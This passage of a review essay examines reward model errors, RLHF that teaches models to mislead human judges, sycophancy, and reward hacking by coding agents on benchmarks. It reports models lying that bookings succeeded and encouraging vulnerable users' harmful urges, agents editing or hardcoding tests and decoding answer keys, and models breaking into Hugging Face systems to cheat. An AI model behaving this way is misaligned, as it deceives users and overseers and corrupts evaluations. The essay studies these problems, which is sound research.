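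Later tests show a less regular pattern. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight public reward models on 967 pairs of answers. Each pair had a good answer and one with a particular fault, such as an invented authority, a missing reasoning step or a reply to a slightly different question. For the legal and policy questions, two attorneys wrote or revised the good answers, and a language model added the faults while keeping the length and structure the same. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the good answer, on average and for the type of fault it handled worst. Guessing would give 50%.

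| Reward model | Parameters (billions) | Average | Worst type of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 0.6 | 67.5% | 33.9% |
| InternLM2 | 1.8 | 70.0% | 45.7% |
| GRM | 3 | 74.2% | 21.4% |
| Skywork V2 (Llama 3.2) | 3 | 82.8% | 65.7% |
| RM-Mistral | 7 | 71.0% | 43.5% |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | 8 | 84.1% | 60.9% |
| FsfairX | 8 | 71.8% | 40.0% |
| InternLM2 | 20 | 79.9% | 61.4% |

Within the InternLM2 family, the larger model scored about 10 points higher, but size did not reliably predict scores across families. The 20-billion-parameter model had a lower average than a 3-billion-parameter one, and the two 8-billion-parameter models differed by 12 points. How developers trained a reward model seems to have mattered at least as much as its size.

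The faulty answers in this test are fluent, so if a careful rater would have rejected them, they are examples of a reward model wrongly favoring readable text. But the attorneys may have applied a different standard from ordinary raters. The 3-billion-parameter GRM model did worst on answers that left out necessary caveats, preferring them to good answers almost four times in five. Nonlawyers might well do the same, since confident wording tends to raise people's trust. In that case, the reward model would be predicting ordinary raters correctly, and a larger one might reproduce their mistake more faithfully.

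Resisting readable errors also doesn't guarantee that a reward model will resist gibberish. The 3-billion-parameter Skywork V2 model did well in this test, but Zhang and colleagues fooled a larger version with all 800 responses.

Liu and colleagues also found a repair that takes few resources. They identified patterns in a reward model's internal activations that distinguished the faulty answers it had preferred from the good ones, and made its final scoring step ignore those patterns. This raised accuracy on the targeted faults by 21 points on average and left the other faults mostly unchanged. Like adversarial training, the repair requires examples of the fault.

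Larger judges weren't reliably harder to fool with near-empty answers either. In the Qwen2.5 family, Zhao and colleagues found that judges with 7 and 14 billion parameters best combined accuracy with resistance, while those with 32 and 72 billion accepted such answers more often.

Testing a reward model on fixed answers doesn't measure how much a policy would exploit its errors in training. The story-writing judges that were more accurate on such tests were often worse at training policies. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) measured exploitation directly by training policies against process reward models, which score each step of a solution rather than only the final answer. The policies reached near-perfect scores while their accuracy stagnated. Some of the extra reward came from changes in style that didn't improve the reasoning.

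### What repeated relabeling can fix

Greenblatt's argument depends mainly on fresh labels, and Gao and colleagues offer an estimate of how much these should help. Their formula for reinforcement learning gives a gold score of d · (a − b · ln d) after a policy has moved a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence. Now suppose that developers divide the same distance into k equal rounds and train a new reward model on fresh labels before each one. Each round adds

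(d/k) · ( a − b · ln(d/k) )

and all k rounds together give

R = d · (a − b · ln d) + b · d · ln k

The last term is the gain from relabeling. Gao and colleagues write it as β · d · log(k), but their β is the fitted coefficient b, not the strength of the KL penalty.

Suppose a is 0.5, b is 0.2 and the policy moves a distance of 10 (100 nats). With one reward model throughout, the policy passes its peak and ends 0.39 standard deviations above the reference policy. It ends 1.78 above with two rounds and 3.17 above with four. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds 1.39.

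The improvement can't continue forever, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds. They derived it from single-round experiments and left repeated relabeling to later work. The formula assumes that the distances add up and that a and b stay the same, so each new reward model has to be as reliable for the current policy as the first one was for the reference policy. Gleave doubts that it will be. If the labels fix only the cases that raters saw, the gold score will start to fall earlier in later rounds than the formula predicts.

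*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Fresh labels could quickly correct this error. To help the reward model keep up with the policy, the paper proposes letting it use the policy's internal activations, which looked very different in overoptimized and normal responses. The activations might reveal a problem sooner, but they can't show whether people are right to approve of an output.

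More labels from the same raters won't remove adversarial outputs that most of those raters prefer. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer a summary that falsely calls a bridge safe to an accurate one. A reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will score the false summary 0.41 points higher, however many comparisons it learns from. Majority voting makes the problem worse, because a panel of three such raters will choose the false summary 65% of the time, and a panel of 101 will do so 98% of the time.

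Relabeling may even increase the number of such summaries. Removing the errors that raters catch lets developers train the policy for longer, which gives it more opportunities to find the errors that raters miss.

### A reward that favored goblins

Leading developers also find exploits in models they have already released. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how several versions of ChatGPT came to keep using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 was released, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed the creatures asked for a check.

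ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to favor outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins over outputs for the same tasks that didn't. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the source of the mentions as a reward model. OpenAI calls it a "reward signal" and doesn't explain how it worked.

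The goblins were fluent, and users eventually found them annoying, so this looks most like a readable reward model error. That classification is uncertain because OpenAI thought a single goblin could be charming, and a rater comparing two answers might have sincerely preferred the one with the goblin. If so, the reward predicted that preference correctly, and the mistake was judging answers one at a time when the problem was how often the joke recurred.

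OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy personality was active, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion when it was inactive. Developers had also reused some of the models' outputs as training examples. OpenAI later found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples used to train GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered mentions of creatures such as goblins and gremlins out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. It never had that personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to instruct its coding tool not to mention them. Greenblatt had argued that an exploit does little harm if feedback corrects the policy by the end of training. But here, reused outputs could spread the behavior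 to the next model before anyone had found the cause.

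## Does training on human approval teach models to mislead people?

Training on human approval can teach models to mislead people, but experiments so far don't show that more capable models learn this more readily. Wen and colleagues found that RLHF made two small language models better at getting people to approve their wrong answers. A later check of the code showed that one of these models had rarely seen enough text to answer correctly. Models trained on feedback from users have behaved worse, and some learned to lie, but mostly where honest answers got little reward.

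### Wrong answers that people approve

The experiment used two tasks with known answers, so the researchers could compare people's judgments with the truth. In the reading task, each question is about a story of roughly 5,000 tokens, and the model picks one of two possible answers and argues for it. In the programming task, the model writes a Python program, which counts as correct only if it passes every test the dataset provides for that problem, 34 on average.

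Both policies had 7 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues trained the reading policy against two reward models. One predicted people's verdicts on arguments about such stories, and the other predicted which of two chatbot answers users of a public comparison site would prefer. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the programming policy for passing the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, people had checked programs in a similar way, writing 2.4 simple tests on average.

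The researchers then hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students, to judge the reading answers, and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. Judges had three minutes for each answer, with access to the story, and ten minutes for each program, on which they could run their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

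On 250 questions per task, approval rose in all three setups while correctness barely changed. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that people approved, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Setup | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
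| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Judges did worse than chance when they evaluated output from the model trained with the task-specific reward model. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't trying less hard. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the judges, depending on the setup, which means the result didn't come from a few gullible judges.

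Before RLHF, the reading model often invented evidence that was irrelevant or even supported the other answer. Afterward, the evidence it invented fit its argument. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests people thought of. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.1% of the official tests, and a judge saw from its clear structure that it had missed a condition. The trained model's program passed only 32.6%. The judge couldn't follow it, wrote three tests, and approved the program when it passed all three.

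As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies with a reward for actual correctness. Those policies gave more correct answers, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the wrong answers convincing.

In these cases, the models exploited human misjudgment, though the judges worked under tight time limits. At 250 words a minute, a judge could read only about a fifth of a story in three minutes, so judges with more time would probably have caught many of the errors.

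### What the models could see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), a post on the blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind that paper's experiment. When they reran the reading task with the general reward model, each policy they trained gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

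A likely explanation is that the training code cut each story to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length, before the policy read it. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened versions and judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones no longer contained enough information to answer the question.

The reward models received even less information, because they scored each argument without access to any of the story. The policy usually lacked the information to determine the answer and the reward model couldn't check it, so the policy could improve its score mainly by arguing more convincingly. An appendix table in the original paper omits the story from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the policy's inputs, so a reader could easily mistake the omission for an abbreviation.

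Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before it answered. A program also marked which quotations appeared in the story, which should make invented evidence less rewarding. Accuracy rose along with the reward, from 49% (about what guessing would give) to 72%, though an appendix gives the figures as 36% and 70%. In their rerun of the original setup, accuracy had fallen slightly as the reward rose.

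They also tried the new model and the reasoning step with the old restrictions, cutting the policy's stories and hiding them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the large gain had depended on access to the story and not on the stronger model alone. But accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose, so this run didn't meet their definition of reward hacking. In their summary they attribute the hacking entirely to the missing text, which this result contradicts, since the text was still missing. Their definition is also narrow, because a policy that earns more reward while its accuracy stays near chance may still be learning to defend its guesses better.

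The critique has large gaps. It used no human judges, so it doesn't show whether the corrected model's remaining errors would have fooled people. It retrained a policy in only one of the three setups, partly because each run took eight processors about three days.

The original researchers replied that both restrictions were realistic. Common training software shortens long inputs, and many companies can't afford to train on long ones. The researchers had hidden the story from the reward model to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long document, as in earlier studies where human judges couldn't read the whole text. Chandna and colleagues object that the judges in those studies had other help deciding who was right.

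The reply is reasonable about the reward model, since many raters do approve claims they haven't checked. It is weaker about the policy, because a developer who wanted correct answers would be unlikely to train a model on questions it couldn't answer. The human results still show that people approved more of the trained model's errors, but they are poor evidence that ordinary RLHF would produce such a model.

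### When being right pays more

The two experiments suggest that a policy learns to persuade when it can't earn more approval by being right. If so, greater capability could reduce the problem on any task where it lets the policy find the right answer.

Suppose a model answers half its questions correctly and people approve 46.7% of its errors, the rate before training with the general reward model. Then about 23 of every 100 answers are both wrong and approved. If training raises the approval rate for errors to 70.2% without changing accuracy, that number rises to 35. If training also raises accuracy to 72%, the number falls to about 20, even though people still approve 70.2% of errors. If the developer then gives the model harder questions and it again gets half wrong, the number returns to 35. This example combines results from different models, so it is only an illustration.

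The reward model must also score correct answers higher than convincing wrong ones. Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, the optimal policy's ratio of correct to convincing wrong answers is the reference policy's ratio multiplied by exp(δ/β), where δ is the difference in score. If β is 0.1 and δ is 0.3, the ratio grows about twentyfold. If the reference policy gives each kind of answer 10% of the time, correct answers will outnumber convincing wrong ones by about twenty to one after training. If it gives correct answers only 0.1% of the time and convincing wrong ones still 10%, the wrong ones will outnumber the correct ones by about five to one even after training. If the reward model scores both kinds the same, δ is zero and the ratio doesn't change, however capable the policy is.

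In the programming task, a program that passed only the two easiest tests received the same reward as a perfect one. The policy could have learned to write better programs, since correctness improved in the control that rewarded passing every test. This makes the programming result stronger evidence than the reading results. The programs also fooled people, unlike those from coding agents that only have to get past automated tests.

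The study has its own weaknesses. The reward was a rule that imitated human checking, and only ten people judged the programs. The study's code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that judges found hard to read.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in another setting. RLHF greatly increased the share of a model's answers that received the top satisfaction rating, to more than 80%. But the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims, and literally true but misleading statements.

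None of these experiments compared policies of different capability under the same training. The critique changed the model, but its best result also depended on changing what the model could read.

### Feedback from users

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people. They note that this has already happened in released products, but with feedback from users rather than paid raters. Users rate answers to their own questions, often about their own lives, and may reveal a lot about themselves in the conversation. The policy usually has no information about a paid rater, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

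In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on simulated conversations. Other language models played the users and rated the model's replies from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations served as examples to imitate and the worst-rated sixteenth as examples to avoid.

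In one scenario, a user asked for help booking a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a poor rating when told about it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another scenario, users described urges to gamble, drink or steal and gave high ratings to replies that encouraged them. The model had already had safety training, yet it learned to encourage these urges within a few rounds of training.

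Few real users would reward such advice, so the researchers repeated the second scenario with only 2% of users rating that way. A short profile described these users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Even when half the users were vulnerable and differed from the rest only in their favorite color, the model learned to tell them apart by color. When nothing in the opening message distinguished the two groups, it identified vulnerable users from later replies, though less accurately, and behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with them and 20% of those with other users.

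This is a problem for developers who test a model on average users. After training in which 2% of users were vulnerable, the model's scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (flattering people or agreeing with them regardless of the truth) were no worse than before.

Williams and colleagues also tried two fixes. Mixing in ordinary safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the data worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead, which is harder to recognize as misconduct.

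The harmful pattern also appeared in three Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues report no trend with size, and they tuned the training less carefully for these models, so the comparison shows only that even the largest can learn the pattern.

The scenarios were also designed so that honesty earned poor ratings. The booking tool always failed, so the model could never earn a good rating by booking the flight. A more capable assistant in the real world might find another way to book it. But it would have no such alternative with a user who wants to hear that gambling is a good idea, because that user dislikes the honest answer itself.

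### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. Users' ratings can favor agreeable answers, so the new reward probably contributed to the increase in sycophancy. However, OpenAI presented this as an early assessment and published no experiment that isolated the cause.

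OpenAI's checks before release relied partly on the same kind of approval. Its standard tests generally looked good, and in a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. It began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after completing the release, and later called the decision to launch a mistake.

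The GPT-4o incident is the clearest case of the problem in a widely used product. Fresh ratings from the same users might well have reinforced the behavior. But the incident doesn't show whether the problem worsens with capability, because OpenAI had changed how it trained and rewarded the model and didn't compare weaker and stronger models under the new reward.

### Do larger models give in more?

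Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia work out when a learned reward makes a policy more sycophantic in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). Suppose that a user states a false belief and the reference policy would agree with it with probability p. Let m₁ be the average of exp(reward/β) over the answers that agree, and m₀ the average over those that correct the user. Under the best policy for the penalized reward, the probability of agreeing changes by

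p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / ( p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀ )

Agreement therefore becomes more common whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. The size of the change also depends on how often the policy agreed to begin with. If every agreeing answer scores 0.1 points above every correction and β is 0.1, a policy that agreed 50% of the time will agree 73% of the time, while one that agreed 1% of the time will agree only 2.7% of the time.

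Shapira and colleagues conclude that the effect almost disappears when a policy is confident of the truth, but this holds only for small differences in reward. If agreement scores one point higher, the same formula raises the second policy's probability of agreeing from 1% to 99.6%. Confidence in the truth therefore protects a policy only if the reward for agreeing is modest or the penalty is strong.

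The researchers tested how often reward models favor agreement on many factual questions where a user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions. Best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. Optimizing for approval can therefore make a policy flatter users on some questions even while making it more truthful on others. The researchers did not vary the policy's capability.

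De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. They kept only questions on which a model preferred the right answer, then added a statement endorsing a wrong one. The models switched to the wrong answer 17% of the time when the statement came from a very unsure user and 55% of the time when it came from an expert.

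A model switches to a wrong answer when pressure outweighs its initial preference for the right one. If it starts with odds of 7 to 1 in favor of the right answer, a statement must divide those odds by more than 7 to make it switch. Larger models generally switched less. Instruction tuning, which here means all training after a model has learned to predict text, made some small models easier to sway but usually made large ones more resistant. The large tuned models started with higher odds on the right answer, and pressure reduced those odds less.

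*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) also reports that larger models gave in less often but tended to become more confident even when they abandoned a correct answer. Since confident wording raises people's trust, their remaining errors could be more misleading.

Both studies are evidence against the idea that sycophancy simply grows with capability, at least on questions with a factual answer. Neither shows what training on human approval contributed, because both compared finished models, whose developers had used different data and methods, and because instruction tuning includes much besides RLHF.

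Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on each of three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, before and after the training stage that uses preferences between answers. The models' sycophancy scores before that stage were already at least 92% of their scores after it. The preference stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

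Most of the sycophancy in these models probably didn't come from training on preferences. Earlier stages may matter more, because there the models learn to imitate text and example answers that are themselves sycophantic. The result doesn't rule out a larger effect where the reward favors agreement more strongly, as it may have in the GPT-4o update. It also can't show a trend, because it covers only three models in a narrow range of sizes.

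### Training for persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment that varied both scale and training and measured the effect on real people. The 76,977 participants, all adults in the United Kingdom, rated their agreement with a political statement before and after a conversation in which one of 19 language models tried to change their minds. The researchers then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

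Larger models were more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computation used for a model's original training added about 1.6 percentage points to the change in opinion. When the researchers gave open models identical further training, scale alone added 1.8 points for each tenfold increase, and the larger models also made more accurate claims.

Training for persuasion had a different effect. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. At each turn, the policy wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. For Llama models with 8 and 405 billion parameters, this added 2.3 points of persuasion on average and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Choosing the best of 12 replies has a KL divergence of at most 1.6 nats, so accuracy fell measurably even under slight optimization.

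The 8-billion-parameter model became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. The gain was only about 0.6 points for models that their developers had already trained extensively. Those models' replies may have been too similar for the reward model's choice among them to make much difference.

Changes that developers made between releases affected persuasiveness more than scale did. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two were probably the same size. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model trained with a hundred times the computation of the largest ones they tested would gain 3.2 points. The share of claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower for the March version of GPT-4o than for the August version.

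This reward measured changes in people's opinions, not their approval, and people can change their minds without liking an answer. But it shared a weakness with approval rewards, since it didn't check whether the claims that changed people's minds were true.

The models didn't seem to persuade people by lying. The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors seem to have been a side effect of making more claims. When told to pack its arguments with facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

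## Do more capable models exploit their evaluators more often?

More capable models exploit their evaluators more often in some tests and less often in others. A model's training and the opportunities a test offers seem to matter more than capability. The exploits have become more sophisticated.

Most of the evidence on frontier models comes from programming tasks graded by automated tests, so it is only indirect evidence about reward models.

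### What carries over from coding tests

An automated test suite, like a reward model, is a proxy. It checks a limited number of cases, so a program can pass without doing what the developer wanted. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, expects similar exploits wherever reinforcement learning is used. According to its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a policy rewarded by a judge may learn to convince the judge instead of doing what the user wants.

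Reward models and test suites make different kinds of errors, though. A reward model scores any text, including gibberish, but a gibberish program doesn't run. Test suites also aren't designed to predict human ratings, so these studies can't separate errors in predicting what raters would say from mistakes by the raters themselves.

Unlike the experiments of Gao and colleagues, most of the studies below measure how often a finished model takes a shortcut. The models in these studies are not being trained on the tests and, as METR points out, earn no reward for a high score, so a model that cheats probably learned to do so in earlier training.

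### Two measures that depend on skill

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could revise their programs until they passed a visible set of tests, each covering one feature. A hidden set then checked whether the features worked together, as the written instructions required. The researchers measured reward hacking as the gap between the two pass rates.

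Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, passed more of the hidden tests, so the gap between their visible and hidden pass rates was smaller. The gap was larger for longer programs, and its 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in length.

Deliberate exploits were rare. In one, an agent that was supposed to write a compiler instead stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a table. The resulting program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The same run had earlier produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure around the agent kept the version with the higher visible score. More often, a program's features worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but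 only 35% of the hidden ones.

Visible scores were almost the same for every model, so the gap mostly reflects the failure rate on the hidden tests. The smaller gaps of stronger models therefore mostly show that they write better programs, not that they are less inclined to cheat.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. They told models to follow the instructions and stop if they found a flawed test. A model could pass only by violating the instructions, for example by editing the tests or adding a special case for the faulty test.

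More capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5, the strongest of the eight, passed 76% of one set of impossible tasks drawn from real software projects and 54% of another. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older, less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7.

This measure also depends on skill, but in the opposite direction, because an attempt to cheat counts only if it succeeds. Suppose two models each try to cheat on half their tasks, and the weaker succeeds in 40% of its attempts and the stronger in 90%. Their measured cheating rates will be 20% and 45%, although they are equally willing to cheat. This may also be why Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on altered versions of easy tasks than of hard ones. On a hard task, even a cheating model may have to do much of the real work before the remaining tests pass.

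### The effect of training

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that they could complete honestly or by taking shortcuts, such as reading the answer in a leftover file or forging the result of an earlier step.

Capability explains little of the variation in how often models exploit their evaluators. Across all 13 models, the correlation between task success and exploitation is only about 0.26. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks and never took a shortcut, while OpenAI's o3 completed 87.9% and took shortcuts 11.8% of the time.

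Training seems to explain more than capability does. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture and initial training on text, but V3's later training relied mainly on example answers and R1-Zero's on reinforcement learning. V3 exploited its evaluator on 0.6% of the tasks and R1-Zero on 13.9%, with a similar difference in all four types of task. Thaman cautions that the two models' later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning as the cause.

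Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The exploitation rate rose in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. Across the pairs, it roughly quadrupled on coding tasks but rose by 43% on other tasks. Much of the training involved math and code, so the models may have learned habits that carry over best to similar work. Greater skill may also have contributed, since some models couldn't get far enough in the more complicated tasks to exploit them before this training.

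Training that rewards exploits can also override efforts to give a model good character. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers trained versions of a 20-billion-parameter model on coding tasks that allowed cheating. Earlier training in rules or values didn't prevent the cheating.

Models may still need some capability to exploit their evaluators. In one set of experiments in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), visible hacking appeared only in models that could predict what their evaluator would accept.

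### From one release to the next

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 passing attempts on five sets of agent tasks. They called a pass unearned if it didn't demonstrate the ability the task was meant to test. They counted an unearned pass as a violation only if there was also evidence that the agent had knowingly bypassed the task or misrepresented its work in a way that affected the grade or was meant to.

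Language models made these judgments. As a check, two of the researchers labeled 39 attempts. They agreed with each other on 31, and the language models' labels matched theirs on all 31.

The largest changes were on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks. The table shows the share of passed tasks with a violation and the share with any unearned pass.

| Model | Passed tasks compared | Violations | All unearned passes |
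|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24.49% | 24.49% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73.47% | 73.47% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11.11% | 11.11% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 1.92% | 29.81% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68.27% | 70.19% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% | 4.17% |

The rise for the Claude models may be understated, because Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each task and Fable 5 had one, and a single violation in any passing attempt counted against the task. The rise for the OpenAI models depends heavily on what is counted. Between GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol, violations increased by a factor of 35, while unearned passes of all kinds slightly more than doubled.

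Rates then fell sharply in the newest models. Fable 5.1 passed fewer tasks than Fable 5, partly because a model that stops copying an answer may fail the task, which removes that result from the comparison. But this explains little of the fall. On the 36 tasks that both models passed, Fable 5 had violations on 66.7%.

Luo and colleagues don't attribute the fall in violations to better alignment. Most of the violations that disappeared involved taking solutions from a project's stored history. The researchers did not standardize the agents' access to that history or to the internet, so the newest models may have had fewer chances to cheat.

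On the other four sets of tasks, no model's violation rate exceeded 13%. Rates often rose between releases there too, but many of the changes involved only a few tasks.

METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR wrote that if later models misbehaved much less, they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI's later *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that GPT-6 Astra is reliable across settings.

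### How the results can all be true

How often a model cheats can vary greatly from one test to another. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on three tests. All four cheated on 78% to 100% of a sample of ImpossibleBench tasks, but on at most 2% of EvilGenie tasks. In the third test, the agents could open a folder of solutions and tests. GLM-5.2 used that folder more often than the other three, although it cheated least on ImpossibleBench.

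No single rate can describe a model's general tendency to cheat. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) decline to pool results from tests that measure different things.

Rates of cheating differ partly because some tasks give models more opportunity to cheat. METR's 2025 study found that o3 hacked 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, where it could see all of the scoring code. The second set was also harder, which may have contributed. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 cheated 76.1% of the time on machine learning tasks with planted shortcuts, the highest rate of seven models. Its close predecessor, Opus 4.5, was one of two models that never took a shortcut on Thaman's standard tasks.

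Instructions also affect how often models cheat, but the effect varies. On one set of ImpossibleBench tasks, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. In the experiments with planted shortcuts, telling models to produce valid results lowered the average exploitation rate by only about 6 percentage points.

Harder tasks also increase exploitation, and this effect is easy to confuse with that of capability. Thaman made harder versions of each task by adding more data, tighter limits and more checks, while leaving the shortcuts unchanged. Honest solutions then typically took 23 steps instead of 12, and exploitation rose for all 13 models. For o3, it rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had taken no shortcuts on the standard versions, took them 1.2% and 1.8% of the time on the harder ones. Those two increases are too small to be reliable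 individually, but the pattern across models is clear. Because developers give stronger models harder work, a benchmark that never changes could understate how often those models cheat in actual use.

Studies also define cheating differently. Under the hidden tests in *SpecBench*, a badly integrated database counts as reward hacking, while Luo and colleagues require evidence of intent in their audit. Roth and colleagues count any access to the planted folder. The note in that folder explained what the files were for but didn't forbid agents to read them, so some agents that opened the files without a warning may have done so innocently. With no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of tasks. This fell to 15.9% with a general warning about unintended solutions and to zero with an instruction not to open solution or test files.

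How evaluators score cheating can determine how capable a model appears. METR estimates how long a software task would take a skilled person if the model completes such tasks half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. A study that compares cheating with benchmark scores may therefore find a correlation partly because cheating raised the scores.

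### More sophisticated, but not always more frequent

A September 2026 review by Rogero for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute concluded that more capable models reward hack in more sophisticated ways, but that the evidence on whether they do so more often is mixed. The institute advocates a halt to the development of superhuman AI, which gives it a reason to emphasize alarming cases, but the review also includes less alarming results, such as those of *SpecBench*.

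It also notes that Cursor, which makes a code editor, found more hacking in more capable models, except for OpenAI's GPT models. In *ImpossibleBench*, the Claude models were the exception. Because the exceptions came from different companies in different tests, capability alone probably doesn't determine how often models hack.

The evidence that exploits grow more sophisticated comes from a series of incidents. Early game-playing agents stumbled on simple loopholes, such as a boat that circled to collect bonuses instead of finishing its race. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then searched for the answer key and decoded it. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones. In July, OpenAI models broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to cheat on a test.

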